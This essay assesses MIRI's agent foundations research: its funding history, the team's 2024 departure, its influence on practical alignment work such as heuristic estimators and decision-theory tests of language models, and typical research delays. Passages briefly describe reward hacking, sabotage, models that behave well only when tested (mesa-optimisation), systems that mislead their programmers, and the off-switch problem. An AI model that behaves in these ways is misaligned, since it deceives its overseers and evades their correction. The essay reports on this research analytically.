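Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions. He suspected that the advisers were less convinced than he was that safety requires a principled understanding of how AI systems reason. He also thought it was easier than they did for basic research to change which kind of advanced AI comes first. Reviewing a proof cannot settle either question. The reviewers were much better placed to judge whether the papers were correct, new and difficult than whether the understanding MIRI wanted was necessary.

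Before the reviews, Yudkowsky already expected the techniques that would one day make a real system safe to have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. He took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. He may be right about useful ideas, but trivial ideas would also seem obvious to a reviewer. Soares hoped that MIRI's choice of problems would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving them or failing to.

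### A bet on the next review

Gregory Lewis, who discussed the review with Soares on an effective altruism forum that autumn, was not persuaded. He could accept that the case for MIRI's agenda was hard to explain, and he thought that a field as uncertain as AI risk needed a variety of approaches, but he worried more about the quality of the results. Because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, MIRI could in his view hardly hope for a more sympathetic hearing. He thought it more likely that the research was not very good than that everyone had misunderstood it. But he objected to the comparison with a graduate student, since the five results were only a selection of MIRI's work.

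Soares called the choice of papers an honest miscommunication. He had given low odds of good reviews because he thought these papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability. By his account, Open Philanthropy thought he meant only that the outside reviews would be poor evidence, so it relied on its advisers' reviews of the same papers.

MIRI's other donors were also giving less. With four days left, its autumn fundraiser had brought in about $384,000, compared with $955,000 from its fundraisers in 2015. Its income for the year from everyone except Open Philanthropy was about $1.02 million, below the $1.6 million to $2 million it had expected, and the new grant had not yet made up the difference. Soares wondered whether donors expected Open Philanthropy to take over the funding. Lewis suggested, more simply, that donors were responding to a respected organisation's lukewarm assessment.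 Neither had direct evidence.

Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not judge its research more favourably. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice. Shulman won when the next grant came, and he chose MIRI.

### The grants from 2017 to 2020

In October 2017, about a year after the first grant, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding by the machine learning community. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would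 look like a strong endorsement.

This was a much larger change of opinion about the research's quality, the point that had troubled Lewis most, than about its relevance. The advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now thought there was a far more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A grant-maker that funds many long shots can reasonably pay for such a chance without expecting the research to succeed. However, the case rested heavily on one person's judgement, and outsiders could not examine the arguments behind it.

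According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year was half of what MIRI conservatively expected it could spend usefully, and the offer depended on MIRI raising the rest elsewhere. The sum was two and a half times the 2016 grant but below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had decided against giving in 2016.

The success of logical induction helped MIRI win the grant, but much of the money probably went to research outside agent foundations. The grant was for general support, and according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's main focus from 2017 to 2020 was a new set of research directions that required a lot of engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

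The later grants provide little evidence about the quality of the theory. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), MIRI received a further $2,652,500 over two years, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI had changed little. In 2020 it gave MIRI $7,703,750. The four general support grants total about $14.6 million, and only the first two came with a detailed published discussion of MIRI's research.

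### MIRI parts with its team

By 2023 MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time to prevent human extinction. Their first priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and they put public communication ahead of research. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence. The agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI had not tried to expand it.

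Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium and long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulating AI. A commenter outside MIRI argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried to find original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure so far was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed that absolute rest existed, whereas Einstein made rapid progress by giving up that assumption.

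MIRI then announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic, as AI capabilities advanced, that such work would yield significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both.

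The reason resembles the advisers' 2016 warning that the theory would be of little use if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence in nine years, which falls within that period. Most of the advisers had also doubted that the agenda's problems were crucial, but MIRI's leaders did not announce that they had come to share this doubt. They concluded that the work would take too long, which counts against their hope of finishing the theory in time but not their belief that safe AI requires one.

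Some readers objected that the decision fitted badly with the new strategy. If governments halt AI development, somebody will have to use the extra time to solve the alignment problem, and theoretical research is an obvious way to try. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in it to fund it.

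Another reader had drafted an open letter against the move, arguing that such research might become critical once AI systems could help with it. After talking to the team, the reader decided that the researchers would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money and set their agenda independently.

No such institution was ready to take them. Supporters set up AFFINE to raise money for several former members, but it raised only small amounts, and people mostly applied for funding individually. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been unemployed for just over a month and had not found funding. The decision itself, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had opened a Patreon page for regular donations but did not expect it to become his main income.

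Two researchers who had worked on reflective oracles with MIRI had long since turned to other approaches. In the newsletter announcing the team's departure, MIRI also reported that Paul Christiano had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Jan Leike, first author on the grain of truth paper, had just left OpenAI, where he had helped run a large alignment team. Researchers outside MIRI continued to develop the theory of reflective oracles.

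## Has any of the work reached practical alignment?

Practical alignment means making AI systems that exist now or are expected soon do what their developers and users intend. Its methods are training, evaluation, monitoring and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). No known training method, evaluation or safety argument at a major AI laboratory uses logical induction, reflective oracles or functional decision theory (FDT). A theory can also have indirect effects, such as raising a question that someone else answers in a more practical way, giving people something to measure, or changing what researchers do next.

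### What the laboratories test

Laboratories often release a model with a system card, which reports how they tested it. Anthropic (2026) published one in February for Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model. The card's abstract lists tests of the model's safeguards, honesty and effect on users' wellbeing, as well as an alignment assessment. That assessment covers reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), the model's ability to sabotage work, and whether it can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, begins with evaluations of the model's abilities in chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, and of the risk of high-stakes misalignment.

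These are mostly experiments on existing models. A summary can't mention every method in a long document, but it would probably mention one of the three results if the case for a model's safety depended on it.

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to run, and nobody can compute a reflective oracle except in the limit, so no laboratory could use either directly. At most, a laboratory could take an approximation or a principle from them, which is all that MIRI expected.

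Demski and Garrabrant also value such theories for the understanding they give, but they admit that the assumptions that make a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike the real thing. They think this happened with AIXI. An agent inside the world faces problems that AIXI never does, so a version of AIXI that needs less computation would not be enough. By their standard, these theories have not failed just because they lack direct uses, but the understanding they give should inform more practical work.

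FDT is easier to apply, since a person or a language model can reason with it without running a special algorithm. A developer could in principle train a model to follow it, but laboratories have so far only asked which decision theory their models favour.

### Estimates from arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studies what a reasoner should believe about a mathematical claim it can't prove. This question is very close to that of logical induction, but ARC hopes to apply the answer to neural networks. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Reflective Oracles*, has helped lead this work.

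Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, introduce the subject with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved the conjecture that there are infinitely many. But a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, we can multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, which is about 5,200 for N = 1,000,000. This number grows without limit as N increases, so by this reasoning the conjecture is almost certainly true.

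The argument can be overturned by a fact it left out. The same calculation for x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, but one of the two numbers is always even. For twin primes, the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. One correction is that if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number.

Mathematicians often make such estimates informally. Christiano and colleagues ask for a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a claim and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Its estimates should add up as averages do and be consistent with proofs. Repeated or irrelevant arguments should not change them, and the estimator should treat two quantities as independent until an argument gives a reason not to. Christiano and colleagues knew of no program that meets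 all these conditions.

One small circuit, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of two components is on, and each component is on for 3/8 of the possible inputs. If the components were independent, the output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47 percent. But they share an input, and the true figure is 25 percent. An estimator can correct this error by tracking correlations between components. It then needs a rule for combining data on many pairs of components into an estimate for all of them together, and the obvious rules can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

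Christiano and colleagues concluded that logical induction did not solve their problem. A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument above. It would respond to arguments of this kind only after many of them had led to good predictions. The researchers want an estimator that accepts the argument because of its content.

Christiano and colleagues explain why this matters by comparing a proof with a sample. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always does so, but it doesn't show why. The evidence would be just as strong if someone had scrambled the circuit so that nobody could understand it. A short proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would show which features are responsible, and so how the circuit could be changed without losing the property. They think an argument can explain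 in this way even if it falls short of certainty. The traders in a logical inductor can profit from any pattern that holds, whether or not anyone knows the reason for it.

They still see a use for the theory, because formal accounts of learning from experience may help set standards for judging a proposed estimator. ARC later added a standard that resembles one of logical induction's. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Similarly, an efficient trader that could predict a market's errors could profit from them. But the resemblance doesn't show that one idea came from the other. The paper describes a 2012 blog post by Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier work outside ARC's own research, and it stresses that its own subject is deductive reasoning.

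In 2026 this research produced an algorithm that beats a standard method. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of a simple kind of neural network over random inputs. Each layer of the network multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The standard method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. An error of about ε takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each, so the total number of steps is proportional to n²/ε².

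Wu and colleagues start with a description of the distribution of inputs and work out from the weights how each layer changes it, without running the network on any inputs. The description consists of cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the averages and the correlations between pairs. The later numbers measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them reduces the error but takes more computation, in proportion to n/ε² for a network of width n and an error of ε. For wide networks, the method therefore needs far fewer steps than sampling does.

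The theorem covers networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, and it requires a fairly small target error. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method did better than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

The method's advantage grows as an event becomes rarer, which is where the method might matter for safety. If a model did something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. A method that calculates the distribution of outputs could estimate the probability of this behavior without observing it. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability.

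The method is still far from working on a language model. It applies to networks with random weights and doesn't yet handle the structure that training gives them. The computation it needs grows faster with the number of layers than the computation needed for sampling. It also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is possible for a board game but not for everything a user might type. Wu and colleagues did use the estimates for training, but only to make one simple network imitate another with random weights.

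The technique, cumulant propagation, comes from an appendix to the 2022 paper, where Christiano and colleagues called it inadequate as a general estimator. Although it failed to answer the theoretical question, less than four years later it had become a program that is useful in a narrow case. This is some evidence for MIRI's view that idealised questions can lead to practical methods. It is weaker evidence for the value of MIRI's own results, since the 2022 paper uses logical induction mainly as an example of what the estimator should not be.

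### Newcomb's problem as a test for language models

People have used the problems FDT addresses despite the theory's gaps. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. Oesterheld was also the first author of the theory that extends logical induction from beliefs to choices. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld.

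Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, because someone can know what a decision theory recommends in a given case without believing the theory. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect reasoner should score close to 100 percent, while random guessing scores 40 percent. The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. These have no agreed answers, so Epoch AI leaves them out of a model's accuracy and separately records how often the model agrees with evidential decision theory (EDT).

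Anthropic's Alignment Science blog includes the capability questions in a Conceptual Reasoning Index, along with two other tests. The index is meant to measure how well models reason when evidence is scarce and nobody can practically check the answer, so conclusions have to be judged by the quality of the argument, as in much thinking about advanced AI. Newcomb-like problems suit this purpose because they are unfamiliar and confusing, but a question about what a theory implies can still have a definite answer. The test doesn't assume that FDT or any other decision theory is correct.

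The attitude questions come closer to MIRI's original concern, which was how an advanced system would choose. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's finding, from its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. Oesterheld and colleagues first established this trend.

It is hard to tell from these answers whether a model favours EDT or FDT, because the two theories usually agree. Emery Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding those that also measure something else, there were 17, and Cooper thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them. In one, a disguised version of the smoking lesion, Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking. FDT recommends smoking, and so does EDT if one accepts Eells's objection to the case.

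Another 16 of the answers that departed from EDT came from questions that mix decision theory with other matters. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with causal decision theory (CDT) than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone could also answer no because they think an assistant has no duty to raise the matter.

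*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers when the question named the theories. Few philosophers have discussed FDT by name, so this view is unusual among experts. The models may have picked it up from their training text, which probably includes a lot of discussion of FDT from forums like LessWrong, but nobody has shown this. We also can't infer from a stated preference how a model will act.

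Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models act in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma when told how similar the other player is to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told the similarity, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of its answers at 80 percent similarity, but never at the highest levels.

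The models' written reasoning helps explain these choices. It was almost all about the model's own payoff and rarely about the welfare of both players. As the similarity score rose, more models argued that a similar player would probably choose as they did. Those that kept defecting tended to treat the other player as a separate agent that their choice could not affect, as CDT does.

How high r must be for cooperation to be the better choice depends on what the score means. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector gains 2 points while the lone cooperator loses 1. If the other player matches my choice with probability r and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating earns r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 points on average and defecting earns 2 × (1 − r). Cooperation is better when r is above 75 percent. If a player that doesn't match me always defects,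 as most of the models assumed, defecting earns 0 and cooperation is better when r is above 50 percent.

Kundu and colleagues turn this second assumption into a new definition of equilibrium. When a player considers changing its strategy, it assumes that each other player will make the same change with some probability b. Setting b to 0 gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives the strategy that is best when everyone follows it. FDT needs a theory of which systems depend on the agent's decision, and b replaces that theory with a single number. But b must be estimated, and when the researchers did this by comparing the models' answers on existing tests, the choice of test made little difference. Some Gemini and Claude models even responded to scores that were random noise. These models may be reacting to the word "similar" rather than to evidence that the two players'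 choices are linked.

Training can also push a model towards a decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with the payoffs from the example above. The training scored each of 16 attempts by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose 8 attempts cooperate and 8 defect. Each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and scores (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and scores 16/15, or about 1.07. The training therefore favours defection, even though every attempt would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

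After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked in the abstract. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The change depended on the wording. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes 18 of 20 times, up from none. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that situation, it still never answered yes.

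Developers are unlikely to train a model almost entirely on twin dilemmas, and according to the post, the effect could be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents. A commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that even FDT should probably recommend defection in this setting. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can influence a model's decision theory without meaning to. Soares and Fallenstein had worried in 2015 about leaving the choice of decision theory to the system itself, but in this experiment the training procedure determined it.

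This is the closest the agent foundations program's questions have come to practice, but FDT is only partly responsible. Newcomb's problem is much older than the program, and Kundu and colleagues trace the reasoning behind cooperation to EDT and to Douglas Hofstadter's 1985 idea of superrationality. Under superrationality, players who know they reason alike should cooperate. Kundu and colleagues mention FDT in a footnote, as the view that two agents' actions may be logically tied together rather than merely correlated. FDT probably contributed mainly by keeping attention on such problems among people who expected AI systems to face them.

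### Ideas and careers

Demski and Garrabrant did much to explain agent foundations to people outside MIRI. Their *Embedded Agency* contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, made of the same parts, and able to alter herself. AIXI resembles Alexei, but any real machine is in Emmy's position.

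Three of the four problems they derive from this contrast restate parts of MIRI's 2014 agenda: decision theory, world-models and trust in a more capable successor. The fourth, subsystem alignment, was not on the agenda. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may create a helper whose only goal is to make money, and the helper may then propose plans that make money but destroy the world.

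This can also happen by accident. Anyone who searches a large enough space of programs for one that does a job well may find a program that does its own searching, in pursuit of a slightly different goal. Such a program would have a reason to appear to share the searcher's goal. Training a neural network is a search of this kind. Later in 2019, a paper by Garrabrant and four others named this possibility mesa-optimisation, and the term became common in alignment research.

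This argument is the clearest link between the program and practical concerns. Laboratories now check whether a model can recognise a test, and a model that behaves well only during tests is an example of the problem Demski and Garrabrant described. But the argument depends only on the observation that a search can produce another searcher, and doesn't use logical induction, reflective oracles or FDT. The program's way of thinking about agents may have made this easier to notice, in which case its concepts had an influence here rather than its theorems.

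The co-authors' careers are harder to interpret. Christiano and Jan Leike, who had both worked on reflective oracles, were listed first and second on a 2017 paper about training an AI system from human preferences. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system is trained to do what that model rates highly. Laboratories later used this approach to make language models follow instructions, and it became one of the most widely used methods in practical alignment.

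Reflective oracles don't deserve credit for the training method, which uses nothing from them. In 2015, researchers who cared about the safety of advanced AI and were good at mathematics had few places to work on the subject, and MIRI's problems were among the few that someone had already stated precisely. Christiano and Leike might well have developed the same method if reflective oracles had never existed. Christiano was also interested in logical uncertainty before logical induction, MIRI's best-known result, appeared in 2016. He had written a paper on reasoning without logical omniscience in 2014.

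Careers are better evidence when the later work takes up something specific from the earlier work. Christiano's research at ARC partly does this, because it addresses what to believe about unproved claims and explains why logical induction is not the answer. Oesterheld's does too, since he studies the same kinds of decision problem in theory and in language models. Vincent Conitzer, who worked with Oesterheld and Demski on the 2023 theory, also worked on the 2026 experiments on similarity. But Newcomb-like problems already had a long academic history, so these researchers could have found them without MIRI.

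Research on agent foundations also continues as a subject in its own right. A recent survey of technical safety research lists ten papers under that name and puts several related topics in separate categories, including self-modifying agents (four papers) and heuristic explanations of neural networks (five). These counts are not evidence that anyone who builds or tests AI systems uses the research.

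## Can a bet like this be judged by its results within ten years?

MIRI's researchers did not expect practical use to come early, so its absence after ten years counts less against them than it would against a team that had promised a product. Before Open Philanthropy's review in 2016, Yudkowsky wrote in an email, which Soares later published, that he expected conceptual clarity first, then solutions that assume unlimited computing power, and much later solutions that work with whatever machine learning techniques are in use by then.

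Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. People begin by joking that they want AI to have one but that holding it might be dangerous. They make progress when they see the open problem behind the joke, which is how to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal failed completely, as Yudkowsky and Fallenstein noticed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress. A graduate student who knows the proposal and its flaw also knows not to build such a system until someone fixes the flaw. Yudkowsky thought that much of the benefit came from bringing more people to this point, which takes no complex mathematics, and that real gains in safety might take a long time.

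By this standard, a theory that nobody can use after ten years may still be on schedule, but until the schedule's last step it would look the same as a theory that will never be useful.

Soares made forecasts that people could check sooner. In 2015 he named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. The problems were how to reason well under logical uncertainty, how to choose the best action given a model of the world and a set of goals, how to learn about an environment from inside it, how to work out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic world-model, and how to reason about smarter reasoners. Logical induction followed within about a year, and he counted it as serious progress on two of the five, perhaps three.

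He also graded MIRI's progress against his own forecasts, on a scale from 1 (limited) through 3 (modest) to 5 (sizable). For logical uncertainty and the related problem of learning from inside the world, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists a forecast of 3 and a result of 5 for 2015, and 5 for both in 2016. In decision theory he forecast modest progress for both years and judged that MIRI had made it, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). The only shortfall MIRI (2016) reports for 2015 was in error tolerance, the work on agents that tolerate their designers' mistakes, where he expected modest progress and saw limited progress.

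These forecasts were fairly good, and the ones that were wrong about logical uncertainty were too cautious. But Soares both made and graded them, and they were about progress on problems that MIRI had chosen, so their accuracy doesn't show that MIRI chose the right problems.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy published an estimate of whether the problems were the right ones. He asked how likely highly reliable agent design, if it reached a high level of maturity, would be to help researchers significantly in building aligned AI around the time advanced AI becomes possible. He put the chance at about 20 percent if people did relatively little other alignment research and about 10 percent if they did a reasonable amount, and he thought the second figure should guide decisions. He expected some of his claims to turn out wrong or badly calibrated.

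Dewey agreed with MIRI, mostly for the same reasons, that AIXI, Solomonoff's theory and causal decision theory were unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI system should reason. He also agreed that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that there may be a point after which nobody can intervene. He disagreed with MIRI about whether its kind of theory would describe the systems that people actually build.

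Dewey's main evidence was a lack of precedents. MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning, derived from principles that are attractive in themselves. He could find no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one, even though Solomonoff's theory was then 53 years old and AIXI 17. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than MIRI claimed.

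He suspected that a theory of this kind could be true of a system and still not help anyone understand it. For example, someone might in principle describe a neural network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but that description might not tell an engineer how the network works or when it will fail.

Dewey also counted the lack of strong support from AI researchers against the research, including from those who took the risks of advanced AI seriously. He considered whether this was because MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy, yet few philosophers supported it, so good work can lack supporters for social reasons. But he had other evidence that the decision theory was good, including conversations with philosophers who had studied it, and he had no such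 evidence for the rest of the research.

The drop from 20 to 10 percent came from a rival approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Dewey argued that such a system could reach a harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. The approach also suited the machine learning of the time. If the lack of a theory did expose developers to unforeseen problems, he expected some of them to appear early, in systems too weak to do great damage, and he thought researchers would notice them. He made an exception for failures that appear only once a system is very capable.

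Dewey thought that attempts to apply complete theories of reasoning to existing AI systems would be very informative, and that success was the most likely thing to raise his estimate. If the theory was going to help with advanced systems, he reasoned, some early result should already help with current ones, especially if the two kinds of system are similar.

Nine years later no laboratory is known to use any of the three results, so that evidence has not appeared. Two other developments should lower his estimate on his own terms. He thought the theory might apply in large part because advanced AI might look unlike the machine learning of 2017, but the leading systems are still neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Training from human preferences, which is closely related to the approach he favoured, is now widely used, though it remains open whether that method will be enough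 for systems much more capable than people.

### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's account of MIRI's reasons a decent summary, but corrected the impression that MIRI wanted perfect code. He expected any large program to contain trivial flaws, and he did not think an AI system had to be proven safe before being run. He worried about early design decisions that look small but make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the choice in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Decades later, this is still a major source of security holes.

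He thought a serious flaw was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to stop the system from working at all, or to leave its developers with a system they could easily see was misaligned but could not work out how to align in a reasonable amount of time.

Soares agreed that AIXI had had limited influence. He argued that it combines ideas the field was already using, such as complexity penalties and tree search over possible actions, so the combination adds little for someone who knows the parts. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes a better model of useful theory. Machine learning researchers often justify a method by relating it to Bayesian inference, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way.

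With this standard, people could check within a few years whether anyone justifies or corrects a learning method by relating it to logical induction. But the standard weakens his answer about AIXI, because the main recipe of logical induction resembles ensemble methods the field already used. Any influence on practice would have to come from the new parts, which are the betting criterion and the traders that correct prices without making forecasts.

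Dewey then asked for examples of failures that the research would prevent. MIRI's side answered that it had some predictable kinds in mind, such as a system whose goals match its designers' at low levels of capability but diverge from them at high levels, or one with an incentive to mislead its programmers. It did not expect each open problem to correspond to one failure. It said that a better understanding of how an agent should reason about what would happen if it acted differently, for example, would make advanced systems easier to understand in general and so help with many failures at once.

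Seeking general understanding is reasonable in basic science, but it makes the research harder to test. If each problem corresponded to a fault, someone could wait for the fault to appear and see whether the theory fixed it. With a goal this broad, no single failure is clear evidence for or against the research.

### The usual delay

How surprising ten years without use is depends on how long other theories took to be used. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations among nearly 5 million American patents and 32 million journal articles. According to Ramberg (2017), in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*, they could link 80 percent of the articles that had been cited at least once to a later patent, either directly or through a chain of other articles. Patent applications came about six years, on average, after the articles they cited directly. Indirect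 links typically took up to twenty years.

By that measure, ten years is long enough to see some results. But a citation in a patent shows only that an inventor, or someone the inventor read, mentioned an article, and a patent may never lead to a product. Mathematics was also the field that patents were least likely to cite directly, though it had substantial indirect links to them. Since most of MIRI's results are mathematical, the six-year average is probably too short for them.

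Studies of medicine have found longer delays. According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues took important medical interventions whose publications had more than 1,000 citations and traced each back to its first description. The median time between the first description and the highly cited publication was 24 years, and the middle half of cases ranged from 14 to 44 years. Cockburn and Henderson found in 1996 that new drugs typically reached the market about 28 years after the science that made them possible, with a range of 11 to 67 years.

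People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. The studies behind this figure measured different parts of the process, and at least one only added up estimates from others. Medicine also has delays that software lacks, such as clinical trials and regulatory approval. A new way of training a neural network can spread within months, so the medical figures are probably too long for AI. If the right figure lies between those for patents and medicines, ten years is early to judge the bet, but not absurdly early.

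MIRI's favourite precedent, Shannon's theory of computer chess, was also slow to produce results. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described the question as "perhaps of no practical importance". Lipton's *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) dates Belle, the first machine with a recognised master rating, to 1983, and Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to 1997. Shannon's theory therefore took 33 years to produce a master and 47 to produce a machine that beat the world champion. In 1960, it would have been much too soon to judge the theory by the strength of chess programs.

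Shannon's paper described an ideal player, but it also described what an ordinary computer could do, which was to look a limited number of moves ahead, score the positions it reached and assume that the opponent would choose the best reply. Anyone with access to a computer could turn this into a program and watch it play. Even a poor player built this way would have been a sign that the theory applied to real machines, which is the kind of sign Dewey was asking for. Logical induction and reflective oracles came without any such method.

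The theory of computation reached practice faster. In 1936 Alan Turing published his account of what a machine can compute, and twelve years later the first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory did so in Manchester. MIRI cites Turing's work, Andrey Kolmogorov's on probability and Shannon's on chess as evidence that people have a reasonably good record of developing foundations decades before anyone needs them.

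### Why famous successes mislead

That list includes only people who succeeded. A mathematician who spent ten years on the foundations of a technology that never arrived, or that turned out not to need them, is unlikely to appear in any history of it. The list shows that such bets can succeed and that a theory may take decades to prove useful, but it can't show how many bets fail.

The median of 24 years in medicine has the same bias. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues worked backwards from interventions that had become important, so their sample excluded ideas that never did. The figure shows how long successful ideas took, but not how likely a promising idea is to succeed.

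In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis (2004) describes how his team searched six leading journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles that clearly promised a major clinical application of a basic discovery. Two decades later, 5 of the 101 discoveries were in licensed clinical use, and only 1 had had a major effect on medical practice. Three quarters had not been tested in a single randomised trial.

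About one promise in twenty therefore reached licensed use in twenty years. This figure doesn't carry over directly to theorems about ideal reasoners, which are very different from laboratory discoveries about disease. But it does suggest that Dewey's 10 percent was not unusually harsh for basic research that promised a particular application. Ioannidis also points out that researchers often publish negative results late or not at all, which makes even the failure rate hard to learn.

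### What ten years without use are worth

If Dewey's 10 percent is right, roughly 100 of 1,000 research programs like MIRI's would eventually prove useful and 900 would not.

Suppose that 70 of the 100 useful programs would still show no practical use after ten years, because theory is slow, and that 855 of the 900 useless ones (95 percent) would show none either. The other 45 would seem useful for a time through luck or generous interpretation. A program that has shown no practical use after ten years is then one of 70 + 855 = 925, and the probability that it is a useful one is 70/925, or 7.6 percent, down from 10 percent.

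If useful programs usually show their value sooner, so that only 30 of the 100 would still have nothing to show, the probability falls further, to 30/885, or 3.4 percent. If they are as slow as Yudkowsky's order of progress implies, perhaps 95 of the 100 would still have nothing to show, and the probability would stay at 10 percent.

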